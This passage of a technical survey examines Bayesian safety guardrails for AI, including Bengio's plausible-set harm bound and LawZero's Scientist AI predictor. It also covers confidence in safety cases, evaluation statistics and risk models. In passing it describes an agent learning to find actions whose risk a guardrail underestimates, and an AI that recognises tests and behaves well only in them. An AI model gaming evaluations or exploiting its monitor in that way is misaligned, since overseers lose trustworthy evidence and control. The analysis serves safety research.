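Averaging the theories' harm probabilities over the posterior can give far too low a number if the correct theory is in the minority. Bengio and colleagues instead take the highest harm probability among the theories that are still plausible. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep theory number $n$ if

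$$P(\text{theory } n \mid \text{data}) \ \ge\ \alpha \sum_{m\le n} P(\text{theory } m \mid \text{data}).$$

A small $\alpha$ keeps many theories, while $\alpha=1$ keeps only the most probable one.

The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability $\pi$ above zero, that the posterior is exact, and that $\alpha$ is less than $\delta\pi$ for some chosen $\delta$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest harm probability in the plausible set is never below the true one, for any action at any time. The observations do not have to be independent. The proof has four steps:

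1. Take 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. A new observation multiplies this number by the observation's average probability over all the theories, divided by its probability under the true theory. Averaged over the observations that the true theory generates, this factor is at most 1.
2. A positive quantity that does not rise on average has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. This is Ville's inequality. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta\pi$.
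3. Since $\alpha$ is less than $\delta\pi$, and the sum in the definition never exceeds 1, the true theory is then always in the plausible set.
4. The highest harm probability in the set is therefore at least as high as the true theory's.

The theorem allows for misleading data, but not for a miscalculated posterior, which could remove the true theory from the set at step 3.

Choosing $\alpha$ is also difficult, because nobody knows $\pi$. In his February 2024 post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior that halves with each extra bit in a theory's description. A true theory that takes 1,000 bits to describe would then have a prior probability of around $10^{-301}$, and $\alpha$ would have to be even smaller. The guardrail would have to consider almost every theory that the data had not ruled out, however improbable.

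### A two-theory example

Suppose theory A has a posterior probability of 0.90 and gives a proposed action a 0.001 probability of harm, while theory B has a posterior probability of 0.10 and gives the same action a 0.6 probability of harm. With $\alpha=0.05$, both theories are plausible. If their priors were equal, the guarantee holds with at least 90% probability.

| Calculation | Exact posterior | Approximation that settles on A |
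|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible harm probability | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Average harm probability | 0.061 | 0.001 |

If a variational fit drops B, or a set of MCMC chains never reaches it, both calculations give 0.001, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

The bound can drop sharply even if the approximation still includes B. If it gives B a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.10, B falls below the cut-off and the bound drops from 0.6 to 0.001. The average falls much less, from 0.061 to 0.025. Taking the maximum protects against a minority theory being right, but makes the bound very sensitive to small errors in probability near the cut-off.

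Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating the plausible set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone. They also describe a case in which more data may not help, where one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. With a small enough $\alpha$, the exact plausible set will very probably contain both. If tampering with the records is harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt at it. An approximation that keeps only one of the two theories may keep the wrong one, and accurate records would never correct the error.

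### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add a point to the arm's average reward. Rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the high rewards the agent seeks also cause harm. An episode lasts at most 25 steps.

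Each of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible hidden lists was a theory, and all had the same prior probability. Each guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated probability of exploding was above a limit, and the episode ended if it blocked every arm. One guardrail used the posterior average, others used the plausible set with different values of $\alpha$, and one used the true theory, which was hidden from the others.

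Over 10,000 episodes, the plausible-set guardrail blocked almost everything when $\alpha$ was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. As $\alpha$ approached 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it performed about as well as the posterior average. Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions when the limit was 10% per step, because 25 steps at that risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

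Each theory here has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives a 90% guarantee only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.0001, and no guarantee when $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. In a separate test with randomly chosen arms, the bound held more often than the theorem requires at larger values of $\alpha$. But for arms with a true explosion probability of 0.5, the bound usually underestimated that probability when $\alpha$ was large. The good overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, so a check that pooled all the arms would have missed the underestimates for the more dangerous ones.

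With 1,024 theories and a simple likelihood, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly after every step, and the paper describes no approximate inference. The underestimates therefore almost certainly came from leaving plausible theories out of the set. The experiment did not test what happens when the posterior is wrong. The same game would suit such a test, because researchers could run an approximate method on it and count how often the method misses the true theory.

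### Amortised inference

There are far too many theories about the real world to enumerate. Bengio proposes *amortised inference*, which trains a neural network to output posterior probabilities directly. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later query takes little. He expects this to be more efficient than MCMC because a network can learn regularities that hold across many theories instead of examining each one separately.

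He expects more compute to help mainly because a larger network, trained for longer, can approximate the posterior more closely without more data. In principle, this could bring the training error to zero. The system could also spend more time on a difficult question by sampling more theories, much as AlphaGo refines its network's first guess by searching through possible moves.

Bengio considers three ways in which the network could be wrong. Its probabilities could be slightly inaccurate, but developers can measure this error and allow for it. It could consider wrong theories plausible, which would mostly make the guardrail too cautious. The most serious danger is that it could miss a theory, because its own samples do not reveal the omission, just as draws from a variational fit do not reveal a missed mode.

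The two-theory example shows how training can miss this. Suppose training draws theories from the network and compares the network's probability for each one with the prior times the likelihood, divided by a normalising constant that the network also learns. A network that gives A all the probability can reach exactly zero loss by learning a constant that is 10% too small. If a source other than the network proposes B, the loss for B is enormous and training can correct the error.

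Bengio therefore wants a second, more exploratory generator to propose theories. He also suggests including every theory that people have written down, so that the network would miss only theories that humans have missed too. This is a sensible protection against known hazards, but a weaker one against new hazards that a very capable AI might create.

### The Scientist AI predictor

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal where Bengio is scientific director, is developing this idea into a system called Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a safety argument for its central component, a predictor $Q$. Given a context $x$ and a statement $y$, the predictor returns a probability $Q(y \mid x)$. Its target is the posterior

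$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is a prior over causal models of the world and $D_n$ is a fixed set of $n$ observations. The data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The predictor therefore has to explain why people make claims, and it can answer a question about the world without imitating what a person would say. A second trained component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved facts that might bear on a question, and the predictor can average its answer over them.

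Training minimises an objective $J(Q)$ that is zero when $Q$ equals the posterior $P_n$ and positive for every other predictor, so $J$ acts as a divergence, like the KL divergence in variational inference. The paper states this as a requirement but does not give a complete algorithm that meets it.

A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much giving an answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit. This estimate uses the posterior average, whereas the 2024 method used the highest plausible harm probability. In the two-theory example, suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 if the system does nothing. The action then raises the log-odds of harm by 4.2 under the exact posterior, but by zero according to a predictor that has settled on theory A, so a guardrail using that predictor would not block the action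 at any positive limit.

The paper argues separately that the predictor will be accurate and that it will be safe, and it handles approximation error very differently in the two arguments.

### The accuracy argument

The accuracy argument assumes that $Q$ converges to the posterior $P_n$, meaning that as training continues, the share of real queries on which the two differ by more than a shrinking margin goes to zero. Bengio and colleagues use this assumption to prove that confident mistakes become rare. If $Q$ gives harm a probability below 2.5% when $P_n$ gives more than 5%, they differ by more than 2.5 percentage points, so the share of such queries goes to zero. A user who knows that the error is at most one percentage point can also allow for it by treating a reported 4% as anything up to 5%.

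The argument for convergence is that $P_n$ is the only minimum of $J$ and the data are fixed, so approaching $P_n$ is purely a matter of optimisation. The Explainer's averaging should reduce the error further when the system answers a question. These are reasonable arguments that a good approximation exists and that more compute should help to find it. But a unique minimum doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, and the paper leaves the size of the error at any given amount of compute to future work.

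The loss is also a poor guide to errors on rare questions, because $J$ averages over many training queries. Suppose the loss on each query is the KL divergence between the exact and predicted probabilities. Predicting 0.001 when the exact probability is 0.061 then gives a loss of 0.19 on that query. If only one training query in 10,000 is like this, the error adds about 0.00002 to the average, which would be very hard to notice once the loss has levelled off.

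The paper acknowledges that the predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries after any finite amount of training. Those queries will no longer be rare if an agent or an attacker looks for them.

### The safety argument

The safety argument concerns how likely training is to produce a *dangerous* predictor, and it does not require $Q$ to be close to $P_n$. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor as one whose answers, even with the guardrail in place, raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event above a set limit. The probabilities in this definition come from $P_n$, not from the unknown truth about the world, so the theorem does not account for hazards that the exact posterior misses.

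The authors group predictors into narrow bands with similar values of $J$. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the networks have just received their random starting weights. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous}) \le C R.$$

The proof is that the fraction of dangerous predictors is at most $CR$ in each band, so it is at most $CR$ over all the bands. If $R$ were $10^{-12}$ and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. But the paper acknowledges that neither number can be computed directly in practice, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the reasons for believing both are small.

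The authors expect $R$ to be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm occurs only if the guardrail misjudges 100 turns with each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 1% and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. They describe this as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem.

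They expect $C$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, a property they call *consequence-invariance*. This removes a strong incentive to deceive and is probably the most valuable part of the proposal. Ordinary reinforcement learning could favour a predictor whose false reassurance led to a rewarded outcome, but here training receives no information about such outcomes.

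A missing theory could still cause many errors at once, because a predictor that has lost theory B understates the risk on every turn where B matters. If 1% of trained predictors lose B, and losing B is enough to cause the harm, the probability of all 10,000 errors is about 1%, not $10^{-20000}$. The theorem would still be true, because these predictors would count as dangerous, but $CR$ would have to be at least 1%. The paper acknowledges a more general version of this problem, which is that dangerous predictors may not be rare if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

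The paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or compute. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes, along with deliberate misuse. These exclusions do not clearly cover a missing theory, which is an honest mistake that produces coordinated errors. The formal definition of danger includes it, but the argument that danger is rare mostly concerns coordination that would have to arise by accident.

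Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler result for readers who doubt that $C$ is small. If $Q$ converges to $P_n$, and the guardrail would be safe with the exact posterior, the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. This result does not guarantee safety after a finite amount of training. The assumption that the guardrail would be safe with the exact posterior also needs separate evidence, because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much.

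Researchers could partly test the theory by training many small predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it. The paper suggests SGLD as one way to explore predictors with similar losses, though the tests on deep linear networks showed that this sampler can give plausible but inaccurate results.

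### Correcting for approximation error

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues listed the effect of approximation error as an open problem and asked how a guardrail could correct for it conservatively. The correction is easy if the approximation provably misstates the probability of every theory by at most $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's exact posterior probability never falls below $\delta\pi$, so its approximate probability never falls below $\delta\pi-\varepsilon$. The bound therefore still holds if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta\pi-\varepsilon$.

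This works only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\delta\pi$. A 90% guarantee in the bandit game would require $\varepsilon$ to be below about 0.0001, which is as hard to establish from a KL divergence as it was for the neural-network certificates. A realistic list of theories would require a far smaller $\varepsilon$, and no general method can provide such a bound.

The 2026 paper proposes using safety margins and abstaining when uncertainty is large, and leaves an explicit estimator of the predictor's error to future work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the system would give a confidence interval with each probability, so the guardrail could reject questions where the predictor was unreliable. He added that the formal guarantee does not depend on these intervals being correct. In practice, though, protection against honest mistakes would depend on their being correct.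 A network that reports 0.001 because it has lost theory B could, for the same reason, report a narrow interval around that number.

An agent that learns how the guardrail responds makes this worse. Like a policy trained against a reward model, it may find the actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Bengio agreed in the interview that no imperfect guardrail could withstand a fully adversarial agent. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together, and not optimising the agent where the guardrail is uncertain. This could help a great deal with errors made where the guardrail is uncertain, but not with errors it makes with high confidence.

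### Objections and replies

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the 2024 bound, calls the paper technically careful but asks whether anyone can enforce its assumptions independently. If checking them requires already knowing what the guarantee was meant to establish, the guarantee adds little. This objection applies to approximate inference, because verifying that a network has not lost an important theory would require knowing which theories are important. Bengio and colleagues present the bound as a template and list estimating the posterior and searching for cautious theories among the open problems.

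Critics also argue that such a guardrail would block nearly everything. A theory such as "any action that humans don't understand is harmful" is simple and hard to refute, so it might stay plausible indefinitely. The bandit results support this concern. The paper suggests having a human mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would give the system evidence against such theories. Raising $\alpha$ would also reduce the number of blocked actions, but it could exclude the true theory.

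Another objection is that an explicit posterior may add little to an ordinary ensemble, because networks trained from different random seeds may already resemble draws from a posterior. However, a guardrail might need to consider a theory with a probability of one in a million, and an ensemble would need about a million members to include it once on average. An amortised network avoids this problem only if its very small probabilities are accurate, and these are the hardest to learn and check.

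*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a successful Scientist AI would have the same kinds of alignment failures as an agent, and that the method falls short in both theory and practice. Bengio and colleagues respond to this kind of concern by separating the predictor from the code that acts on its answers, so people can inspect the goals in that code. This answers part of the objection, but their theorem doesn't cover agents built around the predictor, and LawZero also plans to develop such agents.

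*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls. Independence matters because a second check that used the same approximate posterior would also miss theory B.

The guarantee may not apply to the first systems. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it requires training a predictor from scratch, and that LawZero would lose it by fine-tuning an existing model, which is much cheaper. He still expects fine-tuning to make models more honest, and plans to measure this with tests of deception. Those tests could provide good evidence about deception, but they would not show whether an honest predictor had dropped a theory that predicts harm.

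## Bayesian confidence in safety cases, evaluations and risk models

Developers usually combine test results, computed bounds and expert judgement when deciding whether to release an AI system. A *safety case* presents these as evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a given use. A claim in the safety case can include a probability, such as "the system fails on at most one request in 10,000", and an assessor can also give a probability that the claim is true.

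### Confidence in the parts and in the whole

A safety case splits its main claim into smaller ones until each rests directly on evidence. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied how confidence in the smaller claims carries over to the main one. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, to part of a safety case about cyber misuse. The main claim was that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The argument for it works only if all seven smaller claims are true. Three are about how quickly the developer detects attacks, revises the safety case and shuts the system down, and the other four justify the steps of the argument.

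If the seven claims are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the seven confidences. With illustrative values between 60% and 90%, the product was 17%. The second method adds up the doubts. The probability that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is false, so

$$P(\text{all true}) \ge 1 - \sum_i \big(1 - P(\text{claim } i)\big).$$

Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the method guarantees nothing. This bound holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as assuming independence.

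Both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven claims to reach 95% confidence in the whole. A safety case with 100 such claims would require 99.95% in each. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be extremely difficult to reach. Making the argument more thorough by adding claims also lowers the calculated confidence, because each claim brings its own doubt. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand, which makes it more subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using such numbers mainly for less critical systems.

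Two separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong and they are independent, both are wrong only 0.25% of the time. But if there is a 2% chance that both rest on the same false assumption, the chance that both are wrong is at least 2%, or eight times as high. Ignoring a shared cause of failure therefore makes the result overconfident when one argument serves as a backup for another. When every claim has to be true, multiplying the claims' probabilities as if they were independent usually makes the result too cautious.

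Barrett and colleagues propose estimating the confidences in the small claims with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing each other's. Their version uses language models as the experts, partly because other people can reproduce the process. However, models with similar training can share an error, so a stable consensus among them is weak evidence of accuracy, much like a low R-hat from chains that all started in one mode.

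Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reassessed the field in March in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* but said little about numerical confidence. They found that the vast majority of AI alignment safety cases are qualitative, and they expect many quantitative methods to struggle with frontier AI. Their main criticism is that these safety cases try to justify a finished system, whereas engineers in other industries record how they reduced risks from the start of development. An aircraft is safe to fly because of many engineering decisions, not just because it didn't crash in testing. The development record also matters for numerical confidence, because how much a test can establish depends on what the assessor already had reason to believe.

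### The worst prior consistent with a belief

An assessor might have good evidence for a single statement, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000", but no basis for choosing a full prior distribution. The assessor can then use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which finds the lowest posterior confidence given by any prior consistent with the statement. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced the idea in 2011, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews the basic result.

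Let $x$ be the unknown probability of failure per trial. If trials are independent, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-x)^n$. The assessor believes with probability $\theta$ that $x\le\varepsilon$, and wants to know how confident to be that $x\le b$, where $b$ is at least as large as $\varepsilon$. The worst prior follows from two choices:

1. The probability $\theta$ has to lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Successes are least likely at $\varepsilon$, so placing all of it there gives the claim the least support.
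2. The remaining $1-\theta$ lies above $\varepsilon$. Any of it at or below $b$ would count in favour of the claim, so the worst prior places it above $b$. It also places it as close to $b$ as possible, where a bad system is most likely to pass the tests.

Bayes' rule then gives the worst-case confidence:

$$c = \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

With $\theta=0.9$, $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, $b=10^{-3}$ and 1,000 trials without a failure, the first term is 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814 and the second is 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037. The confidence is therefore 0.814/(0.814 + 0.037), or about 96%.

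Now suppose the assessor is 90% sure only of the claim itself, that the rate is at most $10^{-3}$. Then $\varepsilon=b$, the two powers cancel, and $c=\theta=90\%$ for every $n$, so more successes would not raise $c$. The worst prior puts 90% of its probability at exactly $10^{-3}$ and 10% just above, and testing cannot distinguish these two rates. The resulting 90% confidence is a lower bound, and most actual priors would give a higher number. To raise the bound by testing, the assessor needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the development process, that the system probably beats the target by a clear margin.

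The formula is exact, so it has no numerical or approximation error. Model error remains, and the assumption of independent trials is an obvious source of it.

### Tests that are not independent

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt independence without rejecting it. Their model adds a second unknown, $\lambda$, the probability that a failure follows a failure. Trials are independent if $\lambda=x$, and a larger $\lambda$ makes successes and failures come in runs. The probability of $n$ successes becomes

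$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)\,x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

At $\lambda=1$, every trial repeats the result of the first, so the probability of passing them all is $1-x$ however long the test. A system that just misses a target of $10^{-4}$ could then pass every trial with a probability of nearly 0.9999.

The table applies this to the example with a 90% belief in $10^{-4}$ and a claim of $10^{-3}$. In the last column, the assessor gives a 5% prior probability to positively correlated trials, and the worst prior assigns that 5% to a bad system.

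| Trials without failure | Worst-case confidence, independence certain | Worst-case confidence, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 92.3% |
| 2,200 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.999% | 87% |
| 50,000 | practically 100% | 11% |

Confidence falls in the last column because a system with a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 50,000 independent trials without failing, whereas the bad system with perfectly correlated trials has a 99.9% chance. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall with complete prior distributions for the failure rate. They prove that, in their setting, worst-case confidence tends to zero if the assessor gives positive correlation any probability. Doubts about negative correlation had no visible effect.

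The worst case is extreme, but it can have ordinary causes. The tests may be too easy, or the program that checks the results may miss failures. An AI model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them would produce the same record. More tests of the same kind would not help in any of these cases, but different tests might, and so might planting known failures to see whether the checker catches them.

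In their other paper, Salako and Zhao work out two exceptions to the decline. The first is when the assessor has some belief that the software is completely free of faults, since a long run of successes cannot undermine that belief. With a 70% belief in perfection and a 5% doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence levels off at about 93%. Such a belief could suit a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but hardly a language model. The second is when testing produces a few failures. A failure among many successes rules out the possibility that every trial repeats the first, so confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure also makes much more testing necessary.

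### Failures of unknown type

Test records often omit details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that allows or blocks a self-driving car's planned manoeuvres. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. The assessor starts 90% confident that the total error probability is at most about $10^{-10}$, and wants 95% confidence in a looser bound.

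As long as the monitor makes no errors, it doesn't matter whether the log records error types. Suppose it makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. Restoring 95% confidence takes about 10 billion more correct decisions if the log only counts errors, but about 10 trillion if it also records their type. This is because, under the worst-case prior, a good monitor almost never makes this type of error, so a single one is strong evidence that the monitor is bad. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor *never* makes it, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and no number of further correct decisions restores it.

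The analysis with less information gave the more optimistic answer, even though both used the worst prior. When logs are incomplete, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every possible division of the errors into types and reporting the lowest.

An earlier paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), explains that a prior is conservative only relative to a claim, a body of evidence and a statistical model. Suppose the assessor who is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most $10^{-4}$ has seen 1,000 successes and asks how likely the system is to survive 1,000 more trials. By the paper's formula, the worst-case probability is 88%, and the prior that produces it puts the remaining 10% at a failure rate of about 0.0008. That prior is the most pessimistic one for this question, but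 it gives the previous claim, that the rate is below $10^{-3}$, a probability of 1. A team that reuses one "conservative" prior throughout a safety case may therefore be cautious about some claims and not others.

### HiBayES

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from evaluations, and their results are not independent either. Questions belong to benchmarks, benchmarks belong to domains such as coding, and a model may attempt each question several times. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present the UK AI Security Institute's framework for analysing such data. Its simplest model is

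$$\text{correct}_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, p_j), \qquad \log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = d_j, \qquad d_j \sim \text{Normal}(\mu,\sigma),$$

where $n_j$ is the number of questions in domain $j$ and $p_j$ is the AI model's success rate there. The domains share $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so a result in one domain influences the estimates for the others. This *partial pooling* pulls extreme results towards the average, most strongly where there are few questions.

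The software fits the model by MCMC, typically with four chains of 2,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 to 4,000 draws each. The user then checks that R-hat is close to 1, that the effective sample size is at least the number of draws per chain, and that the plotted chains overlap like "hairy caterpillars". The user also checks that there are almost no divergences, which are warnings that the sampler could not follow the shape of the posterior. For a model this small, when the quantities of interest are averages, passing these checks is good evidence that the numerical error is negligible.

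The first test estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate as 47% on 1,257 coding questions (95% interval 44–49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions (83–85%). A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, but HiBayES puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Which figure is better depends on what "overall" should mean, and that can't be determined from any diagnostic. The second test compared the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and found much the same differences as conventional statistical tests.

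The third test shows why the choice of statistical model can matter more than convergence. Four AI models attempted 165 agentic tasks from the GAIA benchmark, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. They mostly passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. An ordinary binomial model treats the attempts as independent. If a success rate of 50% came from 1,650 independent attempts, its standard error would be 1.2 percentage points. But if all ten attempts at a task always agree, there are only 165 independent results, and the standard error is 3.9 points. The binomial model's standard error can therefore be far too small even when its chains pass every convergence check. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports that a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these data better. That model may still be wrong, because the comparison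 only shows which of the two fits better.

The prior can also be a problem when data are scarce. In the first test, the prior for $\sigma$ has a scale of 0.1, which implies that domains probably differ by only a few percentage points, but the measured gap was 37. With thousands of questions, the data outweigh the prior. With ten questions per domain, a rough calculation suggests that scores of 5 out of 10 and 8 out of 10 would give estimates less than one percentage point apart. Luettgau and colleagues promote the framework partly because it gives stable estimates from fewer than 20 data points, but here the stability would come from the prior. They also recommend simulating from the prior before using it, which should reveal the problem.

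Their rule for declaring two AI models equivalent is riskier. Two models count as equivalent if the narrower of their 95% intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose an old model solves 500 of 1,000 tasks and a new one solves 5 of 10. With a uniform prior, the intervals are roughly 47–53% and 23–77%, so the models count as equivalent, though the new one could easily be much more capable. An evaluator could instead calculate the posterior probability that the models' success rates differ by less than some margin that matters. With ten tasks, that probability would be low.

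### Sampling a network of estimates

Risk models estimate the harm that an AI system's abilities could lead to. Cyber-risk models published in December 2025 use a Bayesian network built from the estimates of human experts and language models, and sample it to calculate the expected harm. The user can keep sampling until the average settles.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, and each attempt must get through four steps to succeed. Experts think the chance of getting through each step is either 10% or 50%, depending on how much AI helps, and consider both equally likely. If the network treats the four uncertainties as independent, the average chance per step is 30%, and the expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.3⁴ = 8.1. With 100,000 random draws, the standard error of this figure is only about 0.05.

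But the same fact, how capable the AI is, might determine all four steps. The chance is then 10% at every step or 50% at every step, and the expected number is

$$1{,}000\times\frac{0.1^4+0.5^4}{2} \approx 31.$$

This is nearly four times higher, although no expert has changed any estimate. The chance of the worst case, with about 62 successful attacks a year, rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 2. More draws from the first network would only bring the average closer to 8.1.

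The inputs can cause errors just as large. If the chance at each step were 40% instead of 30%, there would be 26 successful attacks instead of 8. Sampling takes both the estimates and the connections between them as given, so a settled average shows only that the simulation has run for long enough. Varying the inputs and connections within plausible limits is more informative because it shows how far the answer moves. A wide range of answers describes what the experts know more fairly than 8.1 ± 0.05 does.

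### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction for very small reported risks in *Probing the Improbable*. A calculated probability is valid only if the argument behind it is sound, so the total risk has two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{harm}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}).$$

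Suppose a report gives a risk of $10^{-9}$, there is a $10^{-3}$ chance that its calculation is wrong, and the risk is $10^{-3}$ if it is. Then

$$10^{-9}\times0.999 + 10^{-3}\times10^{-3} \approx 1.001\times10^{-6}.$$

The total is about a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. A better calculation that gave $10^{-12}$ would barely change the total. Only better reasons to trust the calculation, or separate evidence that the harm is unlikely even if the calculation is wrong, would lower it much. The same correction applies to a tail probability from a variational fit, a certificate for a neural network, and the one-in-a-billion figure that LawZero's safety argument would give with suitably small inputs.

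Confidence in a safety case works the same way. An assessor may be 95% confident in an argument that the risk is at most one in a million. If they know nothing about the risk when the argument is wrong, the overall risk could be as high as about 5%.

### Objections to the numbers

Both new numbers in the correction are guesses, because there is little data on how often calculations of this kind are wrong, and even less on how often harm follows when they are. People could therefore choose numbers that support the view they already hold of a project. The correction is also an argument that might be flawed, so in principle it needs a correction of its own.

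These points count against treating $10^{-6}$ as a measurement, but leaving out the second term is still a guess. It sets that term to zero, which is the least plausible value. Conservative Bayesian inference can also be used here. If the assessor will defend only the claim that the calculation is 99.9% likely to be sound, the worst case is that harm is certain if the calculation is unsound, which makes the total risk about $10^{-3}$. To claim a lower risk, the assessor has to give a reason why harm would still be unlikely if the calculation were flawed. For a familiar technology, that reason could be a long record of safe use, but a new kind of AI system has no such record.

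A different objection is that a probability is of little use when the possible harm is extreme. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a catastrophe counts as practically infinite harm, any chance of it, however small, gives an infinite risk. They point to the British principle of reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Applying this principle still requires a rough idea of how much each safeguard would help, but not a precise figure for the total risk.

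Barrett and colleagues also found credible numbers hard to produce, but they recommend attempting them because the work tends to improve the safety case. An assessor who has to state a confidence for each claim finds out which claims are weakest. In their example, which uses invented percentages, resolving a doubt about whether monitoring would detect new attacks in time raised the overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving a doubt about the shutdown procedure raised it only to 20%. A team can use this kind of comparison to decide which doubt to investigate first, even when nobody would rely on the overall figure.
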